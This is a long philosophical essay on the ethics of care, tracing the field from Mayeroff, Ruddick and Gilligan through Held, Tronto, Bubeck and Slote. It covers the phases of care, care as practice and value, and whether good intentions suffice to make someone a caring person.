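# Care as a practice and a value: the abilities that caring requires, how they are learned, and how to judge whether a non-human agent has them

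## The ethics of care: origins and basic terms

The ethics of care is a family of moral theories that starts from human dependence. Everyone begins life needing others, and most people need them again when they are ill or old. Philosophers and psychologists, many of them feminists, have developed the approach since the early 1980s. Some developed it as a rival to theories built on rights, duties or total happiness, and others as a supplement to them. They treat care both as work that people can do well or badly and as a value for judging people and societies. Most of their vocabulary comes from ordinary speech, where the word "care" has several meanings.

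Suppose an infant wakes at night, crying and feverish. The parent "cares about" the child, in that the parent is worried and how the child is doing matters to them. A grandmother who hears of the fever by telephone also cares about the child, though from three hundred miles away she may be able to do little more. The parent "cares for" the child, in the hands-on sense, by taking the child's temperature, offering a drink, holding the child and watching. Somebody also has to take responsibility for the fever by deciding whether to ring a doctor, finding an open pharmacy and arranging to miss work. The political theorist Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), calls this "taking care of", and a person could do all of it without touching the child.

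The three do not always occur together. A hired night nurse may look after the infant skilfully without feeling much about this child in particular. Still, the philosopher Virginia Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, warns against separating them too sharply. People who really care about world hunger will probably be doing something about it, and looking after a child usually goes better when the carer also cares about the child. (The carer is the one who gives care, and the cared-for is the one who receives it.) Authors also use the labels differently. Held uses "taking care of" for the hands-on work, while Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, uses "caring for" to name the step of accepting responsibility.

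### How the field arose

Milton Mayeroff's short book *On Caring* (1971), a forerunner of the ethics of care, describes caring as helping something other than oneself to grow. The "other" can be a child, a patient, an idea or a piece of music. Mayeroff lists the ingredients of caring, including patience, honesty, trust, humility and courage, and describes a rhythm of acting, checking the result, and adjusting. He argues that the carer must be "up to" the task as well as want to help, which in caring for a mentally ill person means having special training and unusual sensitivity.

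Held dates the beginning of the ethics of care proper to Sara Ruddick's 1980 essay "Maternal Thinking". Ruddick, a philosopher, looked at mothering as a practice, an activity with its own aims and standards. Its aims are to keep a child alive, foster the child's growth, and bring up someone whom others can accept. Ruddick observed that mothers' actual feelings are mixed and often hostile, but the standards apply regardless. She also found virtues particular to the work, each with a closely related corrupt form. Humility can turn into self-effacement, and resilient good humour into denial. Held recalls that until then, moral philosophers outside feminism had written almost nothing about mothering and had not credited mothers with any distinctive thinking.

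The wider public learned of the ethics of care through a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through a fixed series of stages, with reasoning from universal principles at the top. He had based the stages on studies of boys. When he later included girls, they tended to score lower. Carol Gilligan, a developmental psychologist who worked with him, suspected that the scale itself was flawed, and she argued this in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982).

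Gilligan's best-known illustration uses two children, Jake and Amy, and a stock problem from Kohlberg's research. A man named Heinz has a sick wife who needs a drug, the druggist charges too much for it, and the children must say whether Heinz should steal it. According to the account of the exchange in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Jake treats the problem like a sum. He reasons that life outranks property, so Heinz should steal the drug, and that any reasonable person would agree. Amy thinks Heinz should not steal it, since he might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She expects the druggist to work something out with Heinz once he understands the situation. Jake's kind of answer scores higher on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning just as seriously about a different question, which was how people who depend on one another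 can resolve the problem without breaking their ties. For someone like Amy, Gilligan wrote, the moral problem comes from "conflicting responsibilities rather than from competing rights".

### Does the theory depend on a difference between women and men?

Only some of the women in Gilligan's research spoke in this "different voice", but almost none of the men did. Many readers thought she had discovered a women's morality, although she said she was describing a theme, not a sex.

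The evidence for a sex difference is weak. *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (Tronto, 1987) gathered the challenges that had appeared by then. John Broughton reread Gilligan's interviews and found both ways of talking in both sexes. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research on moral reasoning in 1984. Most of the studies showed no difference between the sexes, and where one did appear, the women had had fewer chances to take on varied social roles. Gilligan accepted this for tests of reasoning about justice, but replied that such tests do not measure care. Her reply is partly fair. Walker's review undermines Kohlberg's early finding that girls lag behind, which started the dispute, but it leaves open whether women reason in terms of care more often than men. However, support for the claim that they do came largely from Gilligan and her associates, and Broughton's rereading of the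 interviews counts against it.

Tronto also proposed a rival explanation, that people may speak in the voice of care because they have a subordinate place in society, whatever their sex. Gilligan's own study of women deciding about abortion gives this some support, since she traced the women's reluctance to judge partly to their lack of power and their doubt about their right to make moral statements. Tronto added that Robert Coles's conversations with Chicano, Eskimo and Indian children, and John Langston Gwaltney's with Black Americans, are full of similar moral concerns. She called this evidence circumstantial because, to her knowledge, nobody had tried Gilligan's method on minority groups. Held, writing almost twenty years later, adds that African men showed some of the tendencies Gilligan had found in women, and that some researchers no longer saw a clear difference between the sexes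 when education and occupation were comparable.

None of this troubles Held much. She argues that Gilligan matters to moral theory for having shown that the same problem can look different from a "justice perspective" and from a "care perspective". The merit of the care perspective does not depend on who uses it. Philosophers had left the experience of raising children and nursing the sick out of their theories, and this would still be an omission if men and women answered every interview question alike. Held's chronology supports her argument, because Ruddick had reached a similar outlook two years before Gilligan's book by reflecting on what mothering involves, without any claim about how the sexes score. Tronto adds a tactical reason for separating care from gender, because where people take men as the norm, they will easily hear "different" as "inferior".

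In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings called her approach "feminine" and wrote that it grows out of women's experience. She left it as an empirical question whether women follow it more than men, and she saw no reason why men should not adopt it. Her lasting contribution was a close description of the caring relation, the tie of concern and response between one carer and one cared-for. She used the term "engrossment" for the carer's open attention to the other, with the carer's own concerns set aside. She distinguished natural caring, which comes from love or inclination, from ethical caring, which a person has to summon when the inclination fails, by drawing on memories of caring and being cared for. She also held that caring "must be somehow completed in the other", a requirement that later writers dispute.

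### How it differs from other moral theories

Philosophers usually contrast the ethics of care with three older approaches. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant, ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. Utilitarians ask which action will produce the most happiness overall. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do.

Held thinks that the first two have more in common than their long opposition suggests. Each rests on a single supreme principle and requires people to be impartial and to leave emotion out of working out what is right, though Kantians let emotion help in carrying it out. She thinks such theories suit judges, legislators and strangers in a market but fit the parent of the feverish infant badly. Defenders of impartiality can still allow the parent to put this child first. Brian Barry, whom Held discusses, holds that people may favour their friends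 in certain matters, but only because universal rules permit it. Most defenders of the ethics of care think the claim of the particular child needs no such permission.

What the defenders agree on is easier to see in Collins, in *Care Ethics*, where the philosopher Stephanie Collins reduces a scattered literature to four claims:

- People deciding what to do should use sympathy and attend directly to the particulars of the case.
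- Relationships deserve protection, serve as models for the rest of morality and create weighty duties, to the extent that they have value for the people in them.
- People should have caring attitudes, so that how things go for others affects what they feel, want and notice.
- People should act with the aim of meeting others' interests, and the reason to do so is stronger when the interest is a real need and the action is likely to meet it.

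The qualification in the second claim deals with abuse. Without this qualification, the theory would imply that people should preserve a violent marriage, since that is also a personal relationship.

On the first claim, Collins is more moderate than Noddings, who rejected principles as the main guide to conduct because every principle has exceptions and can set people against those who do not share it. Collins distinguishes deciding what to do from justifying it. A parent should pick up a crying child without consulting a rule, but may still give a general reason afterwards. Sympathy is also sometimes not enough to decide what to do. A nurse with ten patients wants to help all of them and needs some principle for dividing her time. This seems right, and the theory can accept it with little change, since it does not require people to rely on sympathy alone.

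This does bring the ethics of care closer to its rivals. Collins points out that more sophisticated utilitarians recommend moving back and forth between sympathy and principle, and that some care ethicists think Kant's ethics also leaves room for sympathy. Other theorists could accept all four claims. On her account, the ethics of care is distinctive because it combines them and its defenders give that combination a central place. She adds that they do not offer it as the whole of morality. Duties to keep promises or to leave people alone have other sources.

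Virtue ethics is the theory closest to the ethics of care, and some philosophers, including Michael Slote, treat the ethics of care as a version of it with caring as the chief virtue. Held disagrees because she looks first at the relation between people, while virtue ethicists look first at an individual's character. She is also wary of the traditions from which lists of virtues usually come, since nearly all of them were patriarchal. The difference matters in practice. If caring were only a good disposition, a warm-hearted carer whose help never reached anyone would have most of what matters, but Held thinks that carer would be missing a great deal.

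Critics object that the ethics of care gives no definite answer when moral demands conflict. Held replies that the definite answers of rival theories are often illusory. Her example is cost-benefit analysis, which draws dubious moral conclusions from exact figures. This is a good point against the rivals, but it does not help anyone choose between two needy people. She proposes keeping justice and care as separate ideas, with justice coming first in law and care coming first among family and friends, where the basic requirements of justice still apply. She admits that many cases fall in between. She thinks care is the more fundamental of the two, because families have gone on for centuries with little justice in them, while no child survives without care.

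Held's book did much to extend the approach beyond the household to arguments about markets, law and relations between states. She died on 26 May 2026, aged 96. In *Remembering Virginia Held (1929–2026)* (2026), an obituary on the website Ethics of Care, Gilligan calls her "one of the main innovators of the field".

### What counts as care, and its phases

Berenice Fisher and Tronto published the most widely cited definition in 1990. They describe caring as an activity of the human species that includes everything we do to keep up, continue and mend our "world" so that we can live in it as well as we can. This world includes our bodies, our selves and our environment. Tronto explains that the definition is deliberately broad. It lets people care for objects and places as well as for one another, and it avoids the picture of a lone mother with a lone child, since few societies have actually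 raised children that way.

Held finds the definition "almost surely too broad" because it would seem to include shop sales, house building and commercial cleaning, and does not require any sensitivity to the needs of the cared-for. She also finds Tronto's account too narrow in one respect. Tronto says play, creative activity and production are generally not care, but looking after children is often playful and always to some degree creative.

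Tronto has partial answers. She allows that play or creative work can have a caring purpose, and she rules out marketing a new product, which excludes some of the shop sales. She also says she will generally reserve the word for cases that involve both the activity and the disposition of care, which excludes someone who checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job. But these limits come from her commentary. The definition doesn't mention disposition, so Held's objection applies to the wording, if not to the way Tronto uses it. This matters for deciding who can be a carer, because a wider definition requires less of a carer besides useful behaviour.

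Fisher and Tronto's division of caring into four phases has drawn less criticism. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto matched each phase with a moral ability. She later added a fifth phase, "caring with", for how a democratic society shares out the work.

| Phase | What happens | Matching ability | The feverish infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need and judges that it calls for a response | Attentiveness | The parent hears that this is not the usual cry |
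| Taking care of | Someone accepts responsibility and works out what to do | Responsibility | The parent decides to ring the doctor and stay home from work |
| Care-giving | Someone does the hands-on work | Competence | The parent reads the thermometer correctly and gets the child to drink |
| Care-receiving | The cared-for responds to the help | Responsiveness | The child settles, or does not, and the parent tries something else |
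| Caring with | Citizens meet needs in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom | Solidarity, trust, respect, communication, openness to plurality | Every family can get sick leave and a doctor at night |

Different people often carry out different phases, and Tronto expects conflict when they do. In a hospital, the physician takes responsibility for the patient's care while the nurse provides it, and the nurse may notice something the physician missed but lack the authority to correct the treatment. The phases also repeat, because checking how the person has responded to care often reveals a new need. Later sections cover the tasks of caring in the order of the first four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, helping competently and reading the response.

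## Why care is called both a practice and a value

Each of the four phases calls for an ability that a carer may have or lack, so carers can already be judged against standards. In the chapter "Care as Practice and Value", Held concludes that "care" names both a cluster of activities that people carry on over time and a cluster of moral considerations for judging those activities and the relations in which they take place.

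### From labour to practice

Held emphasizes that caring is work that takes time and energy, because people who talk only of loving motives tend to forget the people who do the work. But she thinks "work" is an incomplete description. Someone who hacks clumsily at a tree to bring it down is working, since the hacking has a purpose, but it need not embody any value, even efficiency. When the person tries to do it effectively, the work becomes the practice of woodcutting, which can be done better or worse. Similarly, getting food into an infant is work. It becomes part of a practice of care when it matters whether the infant is getting enough, and whether the feeding soothes or frightens.

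Steyl (2019) notes in *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* that Held's short woodcutting passage may define a practice too broadly. Playing with a dog has a purpose and perhaps some value, yet people do not usually call it a practice. Ruddick defines a practice more narrowly, as something people do collectively and that is defined by its aim. Nobody could be mothering without the aim of raising a child. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adds further conditions, including complexity, cooperation and standards of excellence that partly define the activity. Held's argument does not need MacIntyre's conditions. If she adopts Ruddick's requirement of a shared aim, playing with a dog no longer counts as a practice, and the rest of her reasoning stands.

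### Why a practice needs a value to judge it

Held compares care with justice to explain why a practice that has its own standards also needs a separate value. The earliest practices of justice included revenge and taking an eye for an eye. Over the centuries people reformed these into courts and prisons, and developed theories of justice that they could use to criticise the new practices too. A court can follow its own procedures and still treat poor defendants unfairly. To make that criticism, a critic needs an idea of justice that does not come only from what courts do.

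Practices of care have also changed, but Held thinks there was far less moral theory behind those changes. For a long time in the modern era, people placed mothering "outside morality" because they thought of it as instinct, so they overlooked how unjustly societies had arranged it. She finds a trace of this in ordinary language, where to "father" a child usually means only to beget it, while "mothering" means years of work. Men could do all of that work except breastfeeding.

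Held also thinks that "good" and "bad" are too general to identify what is wrong with a practice. Suppose the staff of a nursing home wash and feed every resident on the same schedule and break no rules, but do not notice that one resident has stopped speaking. They may well be treating everyone fairly, and calling the home "bad" does not explain what they are doing wrong. To explain it, people need care as a value, which brings together considerations such as sensitivity, trust and mutual concern, much as justice brings together fairness, equality and rights.

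People draw the values of care from practices of care and then use them to judge those practices, which is circular. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, reads Held as using reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements until the two fit. They begin with practices that have helped someone to survive and flourish, identify the values those practices share, and use those values to assess other cases. For example, carers may have to try several ways of helping a person with poor mental health, but the same values require them throughout to understand what the person needs and watch how the person responds. On this reading the circularity is harmless as long as people can recognise some successful care before they have a theory of it, which they usually can.

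This also explains why Held refuses to equate care with evolved behaviour, such as the child care that hunter-gatherers could have practised and its modern counterparts. She objects that care practices developed under patriarchal and other forms of domination, and that an accurate description of them would not show which parts deserve to survive. Care in her sense includes only "the values we decide as feminists to find acceptable in it".

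She is right that the history of a behaviour cannot settle whether people ought to continue it. Her wording is weaker, because someone who is not a feminist may ask why the decision should bind them. Randall has a better reply, having tied the values to whether people survive and flourish. But this means some facts about human nature count as evidence again. What infants need to thrive is partly a result of evolution, and a theory of good care has to take it into account.

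### Is it enough to meet the need?

The political philosopher Diemut Bubeck offers the most exact rival to Held's account. Bubeck defines care as meeting another person's need when face-to-face interaction is a crucial part of the overall activity and the person in need cannot meet that need alone. Cooking for a small child is therefore care, but a wife who cooks for a husband who could cook for himself is doing him a service, even if the meals are the same. In a passage that Steyl quotes, Bubeck says that the difference lies in the function of the activity, which is to meet a certain type of need.

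The definition suits Bubeck's political aims. Bubeck (1995), in *A Feminist Approach to Citizenship*, argues that care is a better model for public life than mothering because it doesn't presuppose a lasting inequality of power or a close emotional bond, so a stranger on the public payroll can give it. She holds that meeting needs is the value that guides every form of care and that it also underpins the welfare state. Since no society could survive without care, she wants every citizen to do a fair share of it. In her view, a good carer attends to the other person's reality and finds imaginative ways through dilemmas that look impossible. She calls both care and politics "muddling through" types of activity, in which nobody does a perfect job but a great deal depends on skill.

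Held objects that the face-to-face condition seems to exclude a person in a rich country who works to empower someone in a poor country whom they will never meet. She also objects that requiring the cared-for to be unable to meet the need themselves excludes affection and attention beyond what is strictly necessary. Steyl illustrates this second problem with a woman who is working late and would love a slice of her favourite cake, though she can manage without it. Her partner goes out and buys one. Most people would call this caring. Steyl can count it as care because he defines a need as whatever a person must have to flourish, which includes getting some of the things they want. Bubeck's followers could accept this change, but they would lose her clear distinction between making a child's dinner and making a husband's.

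Held thinks the view that care is only the meeting of needs fails because it ignores motive. Someone might feed, clothe and hug a child while wishing the child dead, and hide it perfectly. On that view, Held argues, this care would have as much moral worth as care given out of affection. She expects some utilitarians to accept this, since the child is no worse off. She answers that the motive would matter even if the child never found out and grew up kind and sensitive. Care expresses attitudes and relationships, and the world is better when people give it from good will.

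Held acknowledges that she cannot argue for this there. She offers a judgement that most readers will share, and someone who defines care as meeting needs can share it too. Steyl distinguishes care as such from good care. He imagines an apathetic nurse who minds her patients' unmet needs only because they threaten her job. She is caring for them, though not in the way one would hope. Someone who defines care as meeting needs can likewise say that the ill-willed carer does care for the child, but that something is badly wrong with the care. Bubeck's definition, as Held quotes it, does not imply that all care has equal worth. That conclusion requires the further premise that nothing is left to assess once the needs are met. Held reads Bubeck as leaning towards that premise, but one can adopt the definition without accepting it.

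The case does not refute the definition, but anyone defending it must admit that caring acts are also judged by standards other than whether they meet the need. This is a large part of what Held means by calling care a value. Her stronger claim, that the motive is part of what makes something care at all, remains unproved. Unlike Slote, though, she does not reduce care to a motive, because she thinks this overlooks the work of caring.

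### Labour, relationship and dependency

Ruddick agrees that care is labour but holds that it is also a relationship. She compares a father dropping off a small child at a day-care centre with the worker who takes the child from him. Both hug and reassure the child, so they are doing much the same work. But the father does it because he already has a relationship with the child, whereas the worker's relationship with the child probably comes from the job. His care can therefore have a significance beyond the labour involved. Bubeck's definition would not capture this difference, since the child needs the same comfort from either of them.

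Ruddick also explains how labour could give rise to an ethics. People remember caring and being cared for, and these memories inspire a sense of obligation. They come to see themselves as people who enter into caring relations and value them. Their memories and self-image continue to shape their ethics, which reshapes both in turn. This is a serious alternative to Held's view because the standards come from the work itself, without a separate value. Held replies that Ruddick assumes the relationship when a theory ought to examine it, since a relation between carer and cared-for can be dominating, exploitative or mistrustful. Held's argument is the stronger one, because a man whose parents looked after him by controlling him also remembers being cared for, and he would need some other standard to see what was wrong with that care.

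The philosopher Eva Kittay writes about a narrower subject, "dependency work", which is caring for people who are inevitably dependent, such as infants and the severely disabled. Workers usually bring some affection to it, but when the work is done badly it can go on without any. Kittay considers the relation moral at its core because one person is vulnerable and the other is in a special position to meet the need. She also examines how the work affects the worker. A mother who spends her days looking after a disabled son cannot spend them earning, so she comes to depend on someone else for money. There would be no reason to include this in a theory concerned only with her motives or only with her son's needs.

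Held wants the concept of care to cover more than the dependency work Kittay writes about, including time and affection that nobody strictly needs. She draws on Ann Ferguson and Nancy Folbre, who group child-rearing with the giving of affection and sexual satisfaction as "sex-affective production". They use the idea to analyse the oppression of women, but Held thinks people could give such care without oppression and should aim to give more of it. This doesn't count against Kittay, who treats dependency work as overlapping with care but doesn't equate the two.

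### How care compares with justice

Ruddick worries about treating care and justice as separate ethics. If responding to need belongs to care, it may seem to fall outside justice, just as economic and social rights are gaining acceptance as human rights. Held answers that justice and care can call for the same help for different reasons. Someone moved by justice supports a right to food because it would be unfair to leave some people without it, while someone moved by care is responding to the hunger itself and to the people who are hungry.

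Held's priorities for law and family life extend to other practices, most of which need both care and justice. Child-care workers should put the children's safety and development first, but they must also treat the children fairly and not tolerate racial discrimination. Legislators allocating money for law enforcement should aim first for equal security, which means giving more to places where crime is a greater threat. They should still show concern for the victims of crime and police brutality. Held thinks police officers can often achieve more by building trust and responding to needs than by enforcing the law after someone has broken it.

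Held's clearest example of the difference between care and justice is a welfare programme. Suppose a state pays its poorer citizens everything that justice and equality require. The taxpayers resent it and look down on the recipients, who feel ashamed, and no official asks whether the payments help. Held would call this programme callous even though the payments are just. She adds that welfare in the United States has often been like this, except that the payments never came close to what justice would require. A caring programme would look at what recipients need, offer them services or jobs, and express society's concern for them.

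A theorist of justice could reply that the contempt is itself unjust, because justice requires respect as well as money. This seems right, so the shame in Held's example does not distinguish care from justice. The officials' indifference to results distinguishes them better. An office could pay a disabled man the correct sum, on time and politely, and never learn that he cannot get to a shop. If it treats everyone alike, he has no obvious complaint of unfairness, but nobody there is concerned with how he is getting on.

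### Which values belong to care?

Held never settles on one list of the values of care. Randall collects seven candidates from different parts of Held's book and adds two from other authors, competence from Tronto and respect from the political theorist Daniel Engster. Four of the nine meet Randall's criteria, which are that a value must be a moral consideration about the relation between people and not only about one person's character, must guide that relation towards successful care, and must stand on its own.

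| Candidate | Randall's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Keep | Carers cannot meet a need unless someone notices it and sees that it calls for action |
| Mutual concern | Keep | Care goes well when the two people's interests are intertwined, and domination breaks this tie |
| Responsiveness | Keep | It covers how well the carer meets the need and whether the carer checks how the help went down |
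| Trustworthiness | Keep | People need to expect loyalty and honesty from each other to begin and sustain a caring relation |
| Competence | Treat as part of responsiveness | An efficient torturer needs it too |
| Empathy | Treat as part of attentiveness and responsiveness | Feeling what another feels could make someone a better torturer |
| Sensitivity | Treat as part of attentiveness and responsiveness | People can use it to inflict pain more effectively |
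| Respect | Treat as part of attentiveness and responsiveness | Not being degraded is itself one of the cared-for's needs |
| Taking responsibility | Drop | It is what people do when they act on the other values |

Randall's list is tidier than Held's, but Randall does not apply the torture test evenly. Attentiveness passes and sensitivity fails because Randall defines only attentiveness to include seeing that a need calls for care. Competence could pass too if it were defined as skill in meeting needs. And torturers might show one another trustworthiness, if that means loyalty and honest dealing between people. The shorter list therefore depends a good deal on how Randall defines the terms.

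Randall's account also answers a different question from Tronto's, because Randall is looking for standards for judging a relation. Randall does not count competence and empathy as values, but explicitly says that good care requires them. Judging whether a particular carer can provide good care therefore still requires asking about these abilities. Randall also uses "responsiveness" more broadly than Tronto does in her phases, to include meeting the need as well as reading the reaction.

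Randall uses the same article to defend Held's view of what care covers. Engster defines care more narrowly, as directly helping people to satisfy vital biological needs, develop basic capabilities and avoid suffering. He therefore excludes arguments about the symbolic recognition of same-sex marriage from his theory. Randall thinks a feminist ethics should address them, and prefers Held's view because it also counts emotional and cultural needs. Randall finds Fisher and Tronto's definition too broad, but Held's counterexamples, such as shops and building sites, do not show this well. Employers and customers there can also exploit or neglect one another, so the values of care apply to some extent. Randall instead gives the example of a person who devotedly maintains and counts a garden of a thousand blades of grass. This person is maintaining their "world", but the activity teaches nothing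 about how to care for people.

### Care as a "thick" concept

Held says that values are embedded in the practice of care. Chadha-Sridhar (2023), in *Care as a Thick Ethical Concept*, finds this unclear. It could mean that every act of caring has moral value, or only that caring and moral value sometimes go together. To resolve this, she uses a distinction that the philosopher Bernard Williams popularized. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate something but say little else about it. Thick concepts, such as "honest", "courageous" and "rude", describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls Peter honest describes roughly how he behaves and also praises him. Chadha-Sridhar argues that "caring" is a thick concept.

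For the descriptive part, she proposes a rough formula in which A cares for B by doing something if A intends it to meet, or partly meet, one of B's needs. The attempt need not succeed, so a friend who brings soup that the patient cannot keep down has still cared for the patient. This is harder to say under Bubeck's definition, which defines caring as meeting the need.

Success counts in the evaluation, for which Chadha-Sridhar gives three tests:

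- **Consequence.** If three people try to help, and one meets the need, one fails and one does harm, most observers will rank their care in that order.
- **Process.** A sick woman asks two friends to bring her a meal, and both do. One is rude and resentful about it, while the other is kind and attentive, and most people would think better of the second friend's care.
- **Scheme.** Doctors who treat the men carrying out a genocide, so that the killing can go on efficiently, are meeting medical needs. They are caring for these patients, and their doing so is wrong.

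"Caring" is normally praise, but the last example shows that it is not always. Some acts invite a mixed judgement, as when one partner does all the caring in a household and mostly enjoys it. Chadha-Sridhar acknowledges that the doctors' care could also be described as good in itself but serving an evil project. She prefers to include the project in the judgement, because critics accuse care ethicists of overlooking how care can be complicit in evil. Either description fits the case, but hers makes it harder to treat the moral question as settled once an act is called caring, which is an advantage in a field that grew up around praise for care.

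Calling care a thick concept does not explain how its description and evaluation fit together. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two. Simon Kirchin, whom Chadha-Sridhar quotes, imagines an anthropologist in an unfamiliar society. A local shows her which acts people there call kind and which they do not, then leaves. Kirchin doubts that she could classify new cases correctly unless she had grasped why people value the acts they call kind. Chadha-Sridhar raises the same question about care and does not take a side. If an outsider could learn to pick out caring acts without seeing what is good about them, then the carer who secretly wishes the child dead is giving care, and Held's complaint is about its quality. If the outsider could not, Held has more reason to say that a definition of care must include what makes care worth having.

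## Whether good intentions are enough to make a caring person

The carer who secretly wishes the child dead does the work of caring without a caring motive. Other people want what is good for the person they are helping, for that person's own sake, but their help keeps going wrong. In her chapter "The Caring Person", Held argues that such people are trying to be caring but have not yet succeeded. On her account, a caring person must be able to do the work of caring and must actually do it.

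If good intentions are enough to make someone a caring person, then attentiveness, competence and the other abilities that Tronto matched to the phases of care are useful to that person but not part of what makes them caring. On Held's view, someone who lacks these abilities altogether is not a caring person, however kind.

### Held's comparison with swimming

Held imagines an adult who is full of goodwill but has a gross lack of sensitivity, the ability to tell what another person is feeling, thinking and wanting. He cannot keep up a caring relation or take much part in looking after anyone, so Held is "inclined to think" that he is not a caring person. She thinks the term works like "swimmer", which people do not use for someone who cannot swim, except generously for a keen child who is still learning. If a deprived childhood left him numb, people may decide not to blame him. If he is working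 on his sensitivity, he is trying to become a caring person, and if he is not, they can criticise him for not trying. Held doubts that anyone is permanently incapable of becoming a caring person.

The standard of competence she sets is fairly low. Someone looking after an infant need not know exactly how much formula to give or how warm to make it, as long as the work roughly meets the standards of the practice. But the person must also be motivated by concern for the infant's wellbeing. Someone who feeds the infant correctly without that concern is only performing the tasks of care.

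Held accepts that, on her view, a mother who already has the right motives becomes a more caring person when she learns more about how children become cooperative. This sounds odd, and most people would rather say that she has become better at caring. Held sees no problem, because she thinks a caring person is someone who takes part in the practice of care, and that the knowledge is part of that practice.

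Held's comparison with swimming illustrates her claim but does not prove it. Being a swimmer requires being able to swim, but "caring" might be more like "generous", which can describe a woman with nothing to give away. Held's better evidence comes from family life. Parents have to tell whether a child is hurt, afraid or only pretending, and children learn to read their parents' approval and disapproval. Both often get it wrong, but in a good relationship they make fewer mistakes over time, and so stop causing anger or hurt by accident. A grossly insensitive parent would keep making the same mistakes, even with good intentions.

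### Slote's case for the motive

Michael Slote holds that caring is a motive, and that the rest of morality can be based on it. In *Caring versus the Philosophers*, Slote (1999) answers the worry that this excuses anyone who means well. He says that a caring person "does her homework", attends to what is particular about the other person, and is absorbed in the effort to help. In a later passage, which the philosopher Julia Driver quotes in *Caring and Empathy* (2010), he says that a mother who cares about her child wants to know how to do the child good, so she sets about learning nutritional and medical facts. On this view, a man who wishes an infant well but never finds out what infants eat has a weak motive, and we can see what is wrong with him without adding a separate requirement of ability.

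Slote also appeals to luck. If a carer does everything possible and reasonable but fails because of something she could neither control nor predict, he thinks her efforts are as good and as praiseworthy as if they had succeeded. Otherwise her moral worth would depend on what Kant called "step-motherly nature". This is hard to deny, since we wouldn't think less of a father as a carer because the pharmacy sold him contaminated medicine.

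The view runs into a problem when Slote extends it from people to actions. According to *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011), he counts an act as right if and only if it comes from a good motive, or at least does not come from a bad one. The article argues that this does not explain which acts are permitted or required. Two equally loving parents may disagree about whether to take a feverish infant to hospital, and either choice would count as right.

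Slote is more convincing than Held on whether a caring person must consciously recognise the value of care. Held says that a person who follows the caring practices of her upbringing without ever examining them can look caring but lacks the right motive, because she has not consciously recognised that value. Slote thinks that good people are concerned directly with how others are doing, and that moral standards are for whoever wants to judge good people. A grandmother who gets up every night for a sick child, without ever having thought about the value of care, plainly has a caring motive, yet she would not meet Held's requirement.

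### Effort that keeps failing

Suppose a man visits his mother every day after her stroke. He has read everything he can find about strokes, and he fills each visit with exercises and cheerful talk. She is exhausted and frightened, and she shows it, but he cannot see it. Every visit leaves her worse off.

Slote's point about luck does not apply to this son, because nothing unpredictable has happened. Any nurse on the ward could have told him how the visits would go. Slote could still say that the son has done all he reasonably can and deserves as much admiration as one whose visits help. Held might agree about the admiration, since she is willing not to blame people for an insensitivity they did not choose, but she would still say that he is not yet a caring person.

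This is partly a dispute over a word, but the case also shows a gap in Slote's argument about homework. People look for better ways to help when they notice that their help is not working. The son does not notice, so as far as he knows he has done his homework. A caring motive leads to ability only in someone who is already sensitive enough to see when he is failing. Held makes a related complaint that thinking of care as a disposition misleads people into believing they are caring when they have misread what the other person wants.

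### When both people mean well

Held observes that two people can each have good dispositions and still have a hostile relationship that benefits neither of them. If a grown child wants his parents to leave him alone, a parent who keeps sending him presents and praise is failing him, however real the affection. Another child may push his parents away but still be glad of the same affection.

Noddings (1999), in *Two Concepts of Caring*, her reply to Slote, describes schools where many students complain that nobody cares. Anyone who talks to their teachers may come away convinced that the teachers care deeply. Noddings gives the teachers credit for this, but she thinks it isn't enough for them to say that they cared. Although the teachers are trying to care and the students want care, they have failed to form caring relations. This may be nobody's fault, but somebody still has to work out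 what in the school makes caring so difficult. A theory based only on motives offers little help, because the teachers' motives are already good.

Slote has a strong argument about praise, though. If the mother's merit came from her bond with her infant, the infant's openness to her love ought to be as praiseworthy as the love itself, and it is not. Likewise, people admire a tutor's devotion to a child with a learning disability, even though it might be better if the child did not need the tutor. Noddings replies that responsive infants, students and patients make a real contribution, and that carers find out how large it was when it stops. She still gives carers most of the credit. These positions are closer than they look, because an infant can help to make the relation good without doing anything admirable. Slote has shown that the value of a relation does not settle who deserves praise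 for it, but people still need to judge relations as well as motives.

Held also makes being a caring person depend on other people when she says that a caring person "will participate in caring relations". Taken strictly, this means that teachers stop being caring people whenever their students do not respond. Noddings accepts some dependence of this kind and writes that her goodness is "not entirely my property". Held then makes a milder claim, that people who lack the capacity for such relations are only trying to be caring. The milder claim is better because a teacher who can win the trust of most children still has that capacity when she fails with a class that has learned to distrust every adult.

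### Care as a virtue that includes success

Some virtue ethicists require success as well as a good motive. Halwani (2003), in *Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics*, treats care as one important virtue among several and borrows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's definition of virtue. She defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired excellence that includes a characteristic motive to bring about a certain end and reliable success in bringing it about. Halwani concludes that a caring person "is not a stumbler" and generally succeeds if circumstances allow.

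This account explains the failures better than either Slote's or Held's does. The father with the contaminated medicine had bad luck once and is as reliable as before. The son at his mother's bedside fails every day in ordinary conditions, so he lacks the virtue, although he may have the motive that goes with it.

Halwani also asks what counts as success in caring. He imagines a woman who is set on saving her marriage although her husband has begun to abuse her verbally and psychologically. Noddings had said that carers take on the goals of the cared-for, but Halwani thinks a good friend should try to reason with the woman instead of supporting her goal, because pursuing it would damage her further. He leaves open whether the friend may actively work against it, since that depends on factors like how fragile she is and how bad the abuse has become. A carer's success therefore depends on what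 is actually good for the cared-for, and recognising this takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation.

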